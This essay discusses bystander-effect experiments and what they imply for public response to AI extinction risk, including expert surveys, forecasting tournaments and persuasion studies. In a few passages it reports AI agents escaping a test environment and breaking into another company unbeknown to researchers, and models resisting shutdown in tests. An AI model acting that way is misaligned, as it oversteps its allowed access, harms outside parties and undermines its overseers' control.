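In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley tested how much people wait to see what others do. They asked students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire, then pumped smoke into the room through a vent. Within four minutes it was hard to see and unpleasant to breathe. According to a textbook from Macmillan, 75% of the students who sat alone reported the smoke, but only 10% did so when they sat with two actors who glanced at it and went on writing. Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three real participants, and in five of those groups nobody reported the smoke. If three people each had a 75% chance of reporting it and ignored one another, at least one of them would do so 98% of the time.

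The students who stayed said they had decided there was no fire, and did not claim to have been brave. Many took the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly.

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, described an experiment in which participants could not see anyone else's reaction. Each student sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom with other voices, all of them recordings. One voice began to choke and beg for help, as if having a seizure. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not tell what the other listeners were doing, or that they were recorded.

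| Listeners, including the participant | Participants who reported the seizure before the voice cut off | Average time to report | Chance that at least one listener would have reported it by then (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses a formula from the paper, 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is one listener's chance of helping and n is the number of listeners. Each person was much less likely to help when others were listening, but the greater number of listeners made up for it. But help would have come later. After 45 seconds, the victim had about a 50% chance of having been helped by a single listener and no chance of having been helped by any of five.

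### Two reasons for doing nothing

Other people's calm cannot explain the seizure results, because nobody could see or hear it. Darley and Latané attributed them mainly to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act when others could act too. A listener could also assume that somebody had already gone for help. In the smoke room, the students had less reason to leave the matter to others, because their own safety was at stake. They seem to have taken one another's calm as evidence that the smoke was harmless. Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior* places the two mechanisms at different steps, since a person has to recognise an emergency before asking whose job it is to respond.

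People who did nothing about the seizure were still concerned. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms when the experimenter came in, and asked whether the victim was all right. They also said that the other listeners hadn't affected them, though the results show that they had. A pollster therefore can't find out whether other people's calm affects someone's view of AI just by asking.

Darley and Latané told five women that the other listener was a premedical student who sometimes worked in an emergency ward, and all five still reported the seizure. Five people are too few to prove much, but the result doesn't support the idea that people relax when someone better qualified is present.

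### How strong is the effect?

Darley and Latané opened their paper with the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, which 38 neighbours supposedly watched without calling the police. Later researchers found that far fewer people had seen the attack and that some had tried to help. The experiments don't depend on that story, but they were small, and the smoke experiment found a larger effect than is usual.

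In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. If half of people would help when alone, an effect of that size means a little over a third would help when others were present. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, when the bystanders knew each other, and when the other bystanders were real participants rather than actors told to do nothing. Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues had suggested in *The unresponsive bystander* (2006) that danger matters because people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and find it harder to justify walking away.

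Richard Philpot and colleagues studied CCTV footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster in England. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and this was most likely when the most bystanders were present. These findings are compatible with the smoke experiment, though the podcast Skeptoid cited them in asking how that experiment could have been so wrong. Philpot's team measured whether a victim got help from anybody, and a crowd can make that more likely even if it makes each member less likely to step in. A street fight is also much easier to recognise as an emergency than a trickle of smoke.

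### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) applies the smoke experiment to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly any intellectual task as well as a human. Yudkowsky considers a fire alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because he could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding that there was a fire. Yet people who hesitate over the smoke will walk out when the alarm rings. He thinks this is because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. In his view, people who hesitate over smoke are afraid of being the only one to react, though they think they are unsure whether there is a fire.

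Yudkowsky argues that no event will do the same for AGI, because people can always dispute what an advance means. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, researchers learned partly that machines were improving and partly that chess was easier than it looked. Even the leading experts may not know how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

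Yudkowsky was writing mainly for researchers who wanted to put off safety work, but he offers a test that anyone can use. If you think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years but find that too uncertain to act on, you can imagine that everyone else gives the same estimate and agrees on what to do about it. If acting would then feel much easier, you were hesitating because of other people, not because the date was uncertain.

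Later events support part of Yudkowsky's argument. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* suggests that a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have served as an alarm if people had widely agreed in advance that it meant human-level reasoning was near. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025, and experts still disagreed. Yudkowsky also expected the heads of major AI research groups to keep publishing articles against worrying about the destruction of all life until the very end. Some prominent scientists do still dismiss the danger, but the chief executives of three leading labs signed the extinction statement in 2023. So respectable people could say they were worried before the evidence was beyond dispute.

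### How groups act without an alarm

Katja Grace (2021) of the research group AI Impacts replied in *Beyond fire alarms* that alarms don't reliably work this way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm rang and the people sitting with actors still stayed where they were. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and left quickly when a fire warden did. Grace thinks alarms work because they wake people who are asleep, make an unbearable noise, and, in places like schools, carry the authority of whoever decided beforehand that everyone must go outside.

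In her view, groups usually escalate their response to danger gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another thinks it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Each uses the others' reactions to decide how worried to be. She thinks something similar happened with recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms. A few scientists worried about certain experiments, and their concern spread until biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to discuss safety rules, although some colleagues objected throughout.

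A model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978 shows how one person's action can lead a whole group to act, and how easily that can fail to happen. Suppose ten people are in a smoky room. One will leave whatever the others do, another will leave once one person has gone, another once two have gone, and so on. All ten end up outside. But if the person who needed to see one other leave is replaced by someone who needs to see two, the first person walks out and nobody follows. The people in the two rooms are almost equally nervous, so we could not use a poll of their fears to predict which room would empty.

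Going first can also be embarrassing. In April 2022 a forum user retracted *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*, a post addressed to leaders of the effective altruism movement. The user called it "rash and ill-conceived" and apologised to everyone on the forum. The post had no clear goals, which was a better reason to retract it than embarrassment, but the apology may well have made others who read it more cautious about raising an alarm.

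Grace is not sure that fear of looking afraid explains the experiments. Listeners in the seizure experiment held back even though the others could not see them. People also hesitate to start dancing or to wear a cape in public, though neither would make them look afraid. She adds that people may overreact when alone and react about right in groups.

Yudkowsky and Grace both think that social pressure makes people too slow to respond to risks. Yudkowsky thinks anyone who waits for a clear sign will wait until it is too late. Grace would rather people kept weighing the evidence, corrected for the pressure to seem relaxed, and built alarms of their own. For example, a lab could decide well in advance that a particular test result would oblige it to stop a project, so that nobody would have to look frightened by proposing to stop. Grace is not especially hopeful about AI, however, and suspects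 that coordinated action will come too late.

### Do people know what others think?

Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which most members of a group, which can be as large as a country, misjudge what the others privately think. If all three students in a smoky room are uneasy but hide it, each may conclude that the other two are relaxed.

In 2022 Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber reported a survey of about 6,000 Americans on climate policies such as a carbon tax. Depending on the policy, 66% to 80% of Americans supported it, but respondents guessed on average that only 37% to 43% did. People who have no idea tend to guess near 50%, which would explain part of the error but not why respondents mistook a large majority for a minority.

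Correcting such a mistake can change what people do. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that most of the young married men they surveyed in Riyadh privately thought women should be free to work outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. When the researchers told some of them the true figure, the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose from 23% to 32%. But a family can act on that information by itself, while a person who learns that many others fear AI still needs those others to act.

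No published study seems to have asked people both whether they fear extinction from AI and how many others they think share that fear. Eom and colleagues asked about the risk to society and to the average American, but those questions are about who will be harmed, not what others believe. The idea that worried people are a silent majority, unaware that most others share their worry, is therefore a guess.

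The guess may be wrong. Whether polls find that a majority fears extinction depends on how pollsters phrase the question. The Argument's poll showed that few people treat AI as a priority, so someone who looks around and concludes this is correct, but they would be wrong to infer that the rest see no danger. Some people may even overestimate the fear after reading headlines that most Americans are terrified.

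An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would ask people whether they worry about the risk from superintelligence and what share of others they think do, then tell a random half of them the true share. If pluralistic ignorance is holding people back, those who learn they guessed too low should become more willing to talk about the subject or write to a legislator.

### Is AI like smoke in a room?

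The emergencies in these experiments lasted a few minutes, and participants could see or hear them. The danger Yudkowsky describes would build up over years and threaten the whole world, and experts dispute whether it exists.

The seizure experiment prevented people from talking to each other. A slow danger gives them time to talk, so the kind of escalation Grace describes is more likely. But time doesn't always help. Nobody who had failed to report the seizure within three minutes of its end ever did. At the institute that became MIRI, Yudkowsky noticed that people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to donate "next year" when that year came.

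Other people's calm probably has more influence when there is nothing to see, as with AI. Fischer's team found a weaker effect in dangerous emergencies, apparently because people recognise those quickly, but few people can recognise a dangerous AI system by looking at it. Calm can also be better evidence about AI than it was in the smoke room, because some of the people who are calm about AI have studied it for decades, while the other students in the room knew no more than the participant did.

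The most important difference between the seizure experiment and superintelligence may be how many people have to act. One listener could save the seizure victim by walking down the corridor, but no single bystander can make superintelligence safe. Each of the five listeners had a 31% chance of helping, so the chance that at least one would act was 84%. If the rescue had needed at least three of them, the chance of success would have been only about 18%, compared with about 97% if each had been as likely to act as a person alone. This is only an illustration and assumes that the listeners decide independently, but it suggests that diffusion of responsibility does far more damage when a problem needs many helpers. Philpot's finding that somebody usually intervenes is therefore less reassuring about AI than about street fights.

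### Were the warnings of 2026 an alarm?

The escape of OpenAI's agents resembles a warning shot. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* uses that term for events such as an AI trying to break out of a lab. A fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense would also have to make it widely known that people should act and that nobody would look foolish for acting.

Something like that may have happened inside the industry, where employees and then chief executives spoke up about slowing down. They might have expected to suffer for it, and each person who spoke made it easier for the next. But they still disagreed about what to do, whereas people in a burning building usually agree that they should leave.

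National polls changed little over the summer, so there is much less sign of an alarm among bystanders. But Yudkowsky's alarm works on people who have already noticed signs of danger, and it could change what they do without changing what they tell a pollster about the risk. Anyone who looked to the president for a signal, as the people in Grace's video looked to the fire warden, heard him dismiss calls for more regulation.

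If embarrassment was keeping people quiet before the summer, they should have admitted less fear to a live interviewer than on an anonymous web form. Polls so far show no sign of this. Quinnipiac, which has long used live interviewers, found more concern than YouGov did online, but the two pollsters asked different questions at different times. A pollster could test the idea properly by randomly assigning half of a sample to a live interviewer and half to a web form, then asking both halves the same question.

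The clearest evidence would come from interviewing the same people repeatedly about how afraid they are, how afraid they think other people are, and what they have done. Suppose a protest next year drew a much larger crowd than the London march. If most of the newcomers had become frightened only recently, the warnings would have persuaded them of the danger in the ordinary way. If most had been frightened for years but had only lately begun to think that other people were too, the warnings would have worked as an alarm.

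## How can an outsider judge a dispute between experts?

Some people who have studied AI for decades are calm about it, while others are frightened. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. In September 2026 Hinton said it would not be unreasonable to put the risk that AI kills everybody in the next ten years at 10%, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Bengio put the chance of a catastrophe at about 20% in 2023. LeCun put it below 0.01% in 2024, less than the chance of an asteroid wiping us out.

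*Experts* (Goldman 2001) asks how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another without first becoming an expert. The novice can't judge them against his own opinions, because he has none that he trusts. A juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses can at least find out whether each was at the scene and has good eyesight. Goldman listed five similar checks for intellectual experts: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and their track record. A later critic objected that it takes expertise to apply these checks properly, for instance to know which credentials matter. The objection is somewhat persuasive in the case of AI, where each check is weaker than it looks.

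### Which arguments can a novice check?

Only specialists can assess whether a model that learns from human writing is likely to absorb human values. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes an event at which Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put this reason for hope to Nate Soares. But anyone can confirm that AI agents have escaped from a test environment, because OpenAI admitted it. Most of the important steps in the argument for extinction are ones that only specialists can assess, and specialists dispute them.

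A novice can also watch how the experts argue. Goldman thinks an expert who answers every objection probably knows more than one who never manages to. He warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor guide, because a well-coached speaker can give them without knowing much. In the dispute over AI, both sides still have replies. LeCun and Bostrom, for example, still disagree about whether a machine would try to preserve itself, and sceptics can answer that the tests in which models resisted shutdown were artificial. Watching such exchanges is more useful for ruling out weak advocates. Someone who thinks "you can just unplug it" settles the question has probably not heard of those tests.

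### When does agreement count?

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even a thousand such followers give a novice no additional reason to believe the guru.

A second expert's agreement adds evidence for a claim only if she is more likely to agree with the first expert when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Suppose an expert would endorse a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Her endorsement is four times as likely if the claim is true, so a novice who began at even odds should now be 80% confident. A second expert who is just as reliable and reached her view separately multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If she merely repeats the first expert, she would have agreed whether the claim was true or false, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. They also stay at 4 to 1 if she follows the first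 expert only some of the time but is no more likely to agree when the first expert is right.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers a survey question about extinction, and their answers converged on 10%. The models had learned from much the same text, which must have included many articles about experts' estimates, so their 241 answers may provide little more evidence than one answer would.

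Human experts are harder to count as independent voices. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that several leading researchers backed Jacob Coxon's warning after he resigned from Anthropic. One was Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, who saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a safety team leader at Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and Hinton called the same figure reasonable at around the same time. These people know the subject well enough to have caught one another's errors. But their views aren't fully independent, because they were replying to the same news and many people in the field first met the argument in the work of Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Sceptics aren't fully independent either,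 since a student may pick up a supervisor's scorn for the subject.

### What AI researchers estimate

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has run four surveys of people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. One question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

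AI Impacts published the next edition of its survey in September 2026, using answers researchers gave in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the same question had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest, and the mean is the average. Suppose nine researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 80%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16%, almost the same as in 2023. If the highest answer were 40% instead of 80%, the mean would fall to under 12% and the median would not change. So when the median is far below the mean, most researchers gave low figures and a minority gave very high ones.

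The median better describes a typical researcher. But an outsider who has no idea which of the nine to trust should use the mean, because picking one at random and believing her gives, on average, a 16% chance of disaster. A few careless answers can raise the mean a lot, though. The doubling of the median also sounds more dramatic than it was. People like round numbers, so many probably answered exactly 5% or 10%, and a fairly small shift in opinion could move the median from 5% to 10%.

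In the 2024 answers, a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* concludes from this spread that the field "can't agree on anything". He is right that there is no consensus for an outsider to defer to, but his conclusion is too strong, since about half of the researchers agreed that the risk was at least 10%.

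Critics doubt the surveys themselves, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that people underrate the method because they misunderstand it. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers to the latest survey, and about 10% replied. If everyone who didn't reply thought the risk was below 10%, the share who put it at 10% or more would fall from 51% to about 5%. Those who didn't reply are unlikely to be so uniform, but people who find the topic silly may well have skipped the survey.

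The researchers' inconsistency is a more serious problem. In the 2024 survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. AI Impacts also asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, and the date was 2098, even though occupations are made up of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes an even wider gap, of more than 69 years, in the 2023 survey. Members of the public may make up opinions when a pollster asks for them, and researchers seem to do this to some extent when a question is far from their daily work.

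### Who is an expert on extinction?

Credentials don't settle much when three Turing Award winners disagree about the risk by a factor of a thousand or more. The award shows that they know how to make neural networks work. But whether a superintelligence would kill everyone also depends on what it could do with a laboratory or a botnet and on how governments would respond, and there is no formal qualification for predicting either.

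The answer depends largely on whom the outsider counts as an expert. Most people who work on extinction risk full time chose to because they already thought extinction likely. In February 2026, 59 people who had signed up for a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause, before 2100. Portfolio describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer. These findings are compatible, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still worry more about deepfakes.

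Employees of the leading companies see models before anyone else, but the AI Impacts survey probably reached too few of them, since their employers publish less than they used to. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading labs that it would lead to explosive growth. The lab researchers may have seen something the academics haven't, or people who expect explosive growth may be keener to work at a lab.

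Definitions of disaster also vary, and headlines often hide how much. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the MIT AI Risk Initiative consulted more than 270 experts, who gave a 10% chance of "catastrophic harm" within five years if nobody adds safeguards. The definition included financial losses of over $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause. A reader who saw this figure next to Hinton's 10% might wrongly think that the two estimates confirmed the same risk.

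AI experts are more hopeful than the public about AI in general. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. An outsider who adopted the typical expert's views would become more hopeful about AI but would still think it had perhaps a one in ten chance of ending or crippling humanity.

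### Who gains from fear, and who from calm?

An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of reports funded by drug companies.

Critics usually accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger, either to advertise how powerful their products are or to get rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, said in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with free, open models. Others accuse the sceptics of protecting profits. The investor Marc Andreessen, who puts the risk at zero, owns stakes in many AI companies. LeCun worked for Meta when he called the fears overblown, and strict licensing could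 have stopped Meta from giving its models away. Even Hanania's essay carried an advertisement from Mechanize, an AI company that was hiring engineers. Safety researchers have interests too, because donors who fear AI often pay their salaries, and Goldman notes that a whole field may overstate its findings to attract money.

Some of what AI companies did in 2026 doesn't fit the claim that they use fear as advertising. If they did, we would expect them to talk about danger in public but not to give up any revenue because of it. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company without the knowledge of the researchers running the test, which made the agents look powerful but OpenAI look careless. It later gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives sounded calmer in the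 press than in private, whereas an advertiser would sound more alarmed in public. But he is only one witness, and he has a cause to promote. OpenAI also kept selling its models. Insider.gr reports that the company launched an earlier Astra model in September, when alarm was near its height, and that its president hinted that the age of human-level AI might have begun.

The theory that AI companies want regulation because it would burden their smaller rivals has a mixed record. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a California safety bill that covered only the most expensive models, which is some evidence against the theory. By 2026 the labs were asking for government rules that bind everyone. They may have become more frightened, or they may have preferred one national law to many stricter state ones.

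The simplest explanation is that many people at these companies are both afraid and competing for money. But neither their sincerity nor a sceptic's investments can settle who is right. A bad motive is a reason to give someone's word less weight, but the outsider still needs other evidence. Experts who speak against their own interests deserve somewhat more weight. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the danger of technology he had spent his life developing. LeCun has kept his opinion since leaving Meta, which suggests that Meta's business was not the reason for it, though he now runs his own AI company.

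### Forecasters put to the test

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether she was right. Nobody can check a prediction of human extinction this way, so the best an outsider can do is see who was right about smaller matters.

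In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests on ordinary political and economic questions. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams for months, and could win money for persuading others. Few changed their minds, and at the end the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

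The superforecasters had better forecasting records than the AI experts, but not on AI. In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts that had come due. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6%. AI did so that July, more than a decade earlier than forecasters on one popular prediction site had expected in 2021, according to Kestin and Soares. Both groups had also underestimated progress on standard AI tests, the superforecasters by more. AI researchers have also expected progress to be too slow, or at least they keep moving their forecasts earlier. In the 2016 survey, they expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2061, and by 2024 that date had moved 19 years closer.

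These errors are a good reason to distrust anyone who is calm because they think powerful AI is far away. They are weaker evidence about whether powerful AI would be dangerous, since a person can underestimate how fast planes will get and still be right that they are safe. The institute found that people who were more accurate on short-term questions did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of long-term existential risk, so the track records available so far don't show which camp to believe about extinction. The institute now also asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public specific questions about AI, and will score their answers over time.

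### Why did argument change so little?

One explanation for the stalemate was that the two sides in the tournament had not really listened to each other. In 2023 the institute tested this with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. A typical participant spent about 28 hours on the project.

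| Group | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | The same, at the end | Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 30% |

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so their disagreement did not come mainly from misunderstanding. They also largely agreed about the near future. Their most useful test was whether, by 2030, a body such as METR would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the result to narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about one percentage point. The breakouts of summer 2026 resemble that test only slightly.

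Both groups thought AI might eventually do terrible harm. The last column of the table suggests that they differed in their starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. The concerned group started from the idea that creating something smarter than ourselves is dangerous unless somebody shows otherwise.

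People who start with different estimates can still disagree after seeing a lot of the same evidence. Suppose a discovery is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Someone who began by giving catastrophe a 20% chance should move to about 71%, but someone who began at 0.12% should move only to about 1.2%. Both have reasoned correctly, and they are further apart in percentage points than before. To bring the second person up to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if the catastrophe were coming as if it weren't.

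The institute chose these people partly because they disagreed, so their stubbornness doesn't show how an undecided person would respond, and newcomers at Kestin and Soares's event did change their views. The result is still encouraging for outsiders, because if the dispute is largely about how fast the world usually changes and who should have to prove what, a historian or a nurse may be able to judge it nearly as well as a computer scientist.

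### Wanting precautions without knowing who is right

An outsider who can't choose between the two groups can divide her confidence between them. If she thinks they are equally likely to be right, she should put the risk at about 10%, halfway between 20% and 0.12%. If she is 95% sure that the sceptics are right, she gets:

(0.95 × 0.12%) + (0.05 × 20%) = 1.1%

A risk of 1.1% is about nine times the sceptics' own estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the small chance that they are wrong. Few people would board a plane with that chance of crashing.

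Whether an outsider should want a precaution depends on how much harm it would do and how much it would reduce the risk. Suppose that delaying superintelligence by a year would lead to 600,000 more deaths, about 1% of the world's annual total, because cures would arrive later. If the delay cut a 1.1% risk that superintelligence kills everyone by a tenth, it would save about 8.8 million lives in expectation among the eight billion people now alive. If researchers learned nothing during the year and the risk stayed the same, the delay would cause the 600,000 deaths without any benefit.

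Some precautions would make sense even if the sceptics were right. Outside inspection of AI agents would help to prevent break-ins, which are harmful even if AI poses no risk of extinction. In the 2024 survey, 72% of AI researchers wanted more safety research, although 34% preferred faster development and 34% slower. Opinion on speed may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. According to a comment published with Hanania's essay, some forecasters may give low estimates of the risk because they expect governments to step in. It would be a mistake to use those estimates to argue that governments don't need to act.

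Critics reply that this reasoning would justify acting against any disaster that somebody can invent and give a 1% chance. People can also invent disasters that would result from not building a superintelligence, such as humanity dying in a pandemic that it would have cured. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strong rule of precaution forbids everything, including the precautions, because every course of action carries some risk.

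The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks a catastrophe deserves action merely because it is possible and very bad. Action also requires some evidence for its probability. In 2008, critics went to court to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists studied the idea and pointed out that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth with more energy for billions of years without destroying it. The experts agreed, and an outsider had no good reason to keep worrying. There has been no such natural test of superintelligence, and about half of the researchers who answered the latest survey put the risk at 10% or more.

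Their figures are still guesses. "Nobody knows how to estimate it," Hinton told the BBC, and a person who says 10% may mean little more than that he can't rule it out. But LeCun's 0.01% is also a guess, and it implies far more certainty. This much uncertainty is a good reason to want precautions that sacrifice little and are easy to reverse, especially those that would help show who is right. A lasting ban on superintelligence would sacrifice much more if the sceptics are right, so an outsider who wants one needs either more confidence that the danger is real or a reason to think smaller steps would fail.

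## What happens when people hear the argument?

The participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration each spent about 28 hours on the arguments for and against expecting an AI catastrophe. Most people outside AI research will never do that and are more likely to hear the argument once, in an article, a film or a talk. Nate Soares gave such a talk at Harvard University on March 11, 2026, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and his audience answered the same short survey before and after.

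### An evening at Harvard

Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections gathered from colleagues and people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies carried on "largely unimpeded by external intervention". People picked one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%.

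About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 who completed both surveys. The mean estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose further, from 50% to 70%, but with so few ranges a median can only move in jumps. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
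|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The people who knew least beforehand changed their estimates the most. All the groups had started with similar estimates, but by the end those who had known least tended to give the highest ones. Their confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the growing confidence as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs. It could also mean that an hour with one persuasive speaker makes a new subject seem simpler than it is.

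Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate the objections. They may be right, but if two people change their estimates at random, both will lower them a quarter of the time.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 57% already put the risk at 40% or more. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they weren't convinced, the true effect was smaller. The study had no control group, which matters less than usual because little else could have changed anyone's estimate within an hour. But some people may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, even though their answers were anonymous. The speaker also co-wrote the study. The survey asked about prior knowledge only after the talk, so people who had just learned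 a lot may have decided they had known very little beforehand. This alone would make newcomers look easier to persuade.

### When opponents get equal time

In June 2023, an audience in a sold-out hall in Toronto heard the argument debated. Bengio and Max Tegmark of MIT defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute opposed it, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023). About two-thirds of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a three-point swing against it, so the opponents won under the organisers' rules, although most of the audience still agreed with the motion.

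Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but the three-point swing is only the net change. If 13% had moved to the sceptics' side and 10% the other way, the swing would have been the same.

The two events suggest that the argument persuades people when its defender does most of the talking, but not when skilled critics have half the time. But the events differed in other ways too. The Harvard audience gave a probability, while the Toronto audience voted yes or no, less than seven months after ChatGPT's release. Still, reading Soares's book is much like being in the Harvard audience, and following the dispute in the news is closer to being in the Toronto one.

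### Articles, stories and a real break-in

Some early tests of warnings about AI were too weak to show much. *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk* describes ten surveys of Americans and Dutch people, with 50 people in each, who estimated the chance of extinction from AI before and after seeing a media item. The researchers counted a higher second estimate as a success and any other result as no effect, even a lower estimate. If an item changed nobody's mind but 20 of the 50 people guessed a different number the second time, about ten of them would guess higher, and the researchers would conclude that the item had raised awareness in 20% of the sample.

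Noah Wilson, an advocate of AI safety, had people read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence, and 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned. However, asking people whether an article has changed their minds encourages them to say yes.

Random assignment avoids these problems. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports an experiment from Johanna's master's dissertation at Oxford, in which 1,200 Americans read a frightening article about AI, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or no article. The frightening article increased perceived risk and support for a six-month pause the most. Of those who read it, 9% gave the risk the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group.

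All three articles increased support for regulation. The hopeful one, which described efforts to reduce the risk, increased it slightly more than the others, though the difference could be due to chance. Its readers were more confident that regulation would work, which fits the evidence that warnings are more effective when they offer a remedy. The hopeful and frightening articles both made people slightly more inclined to read about the subject or start a conversation about it. Johanna warns that she tested too many things at once. She also used just one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles may explain part of the result.

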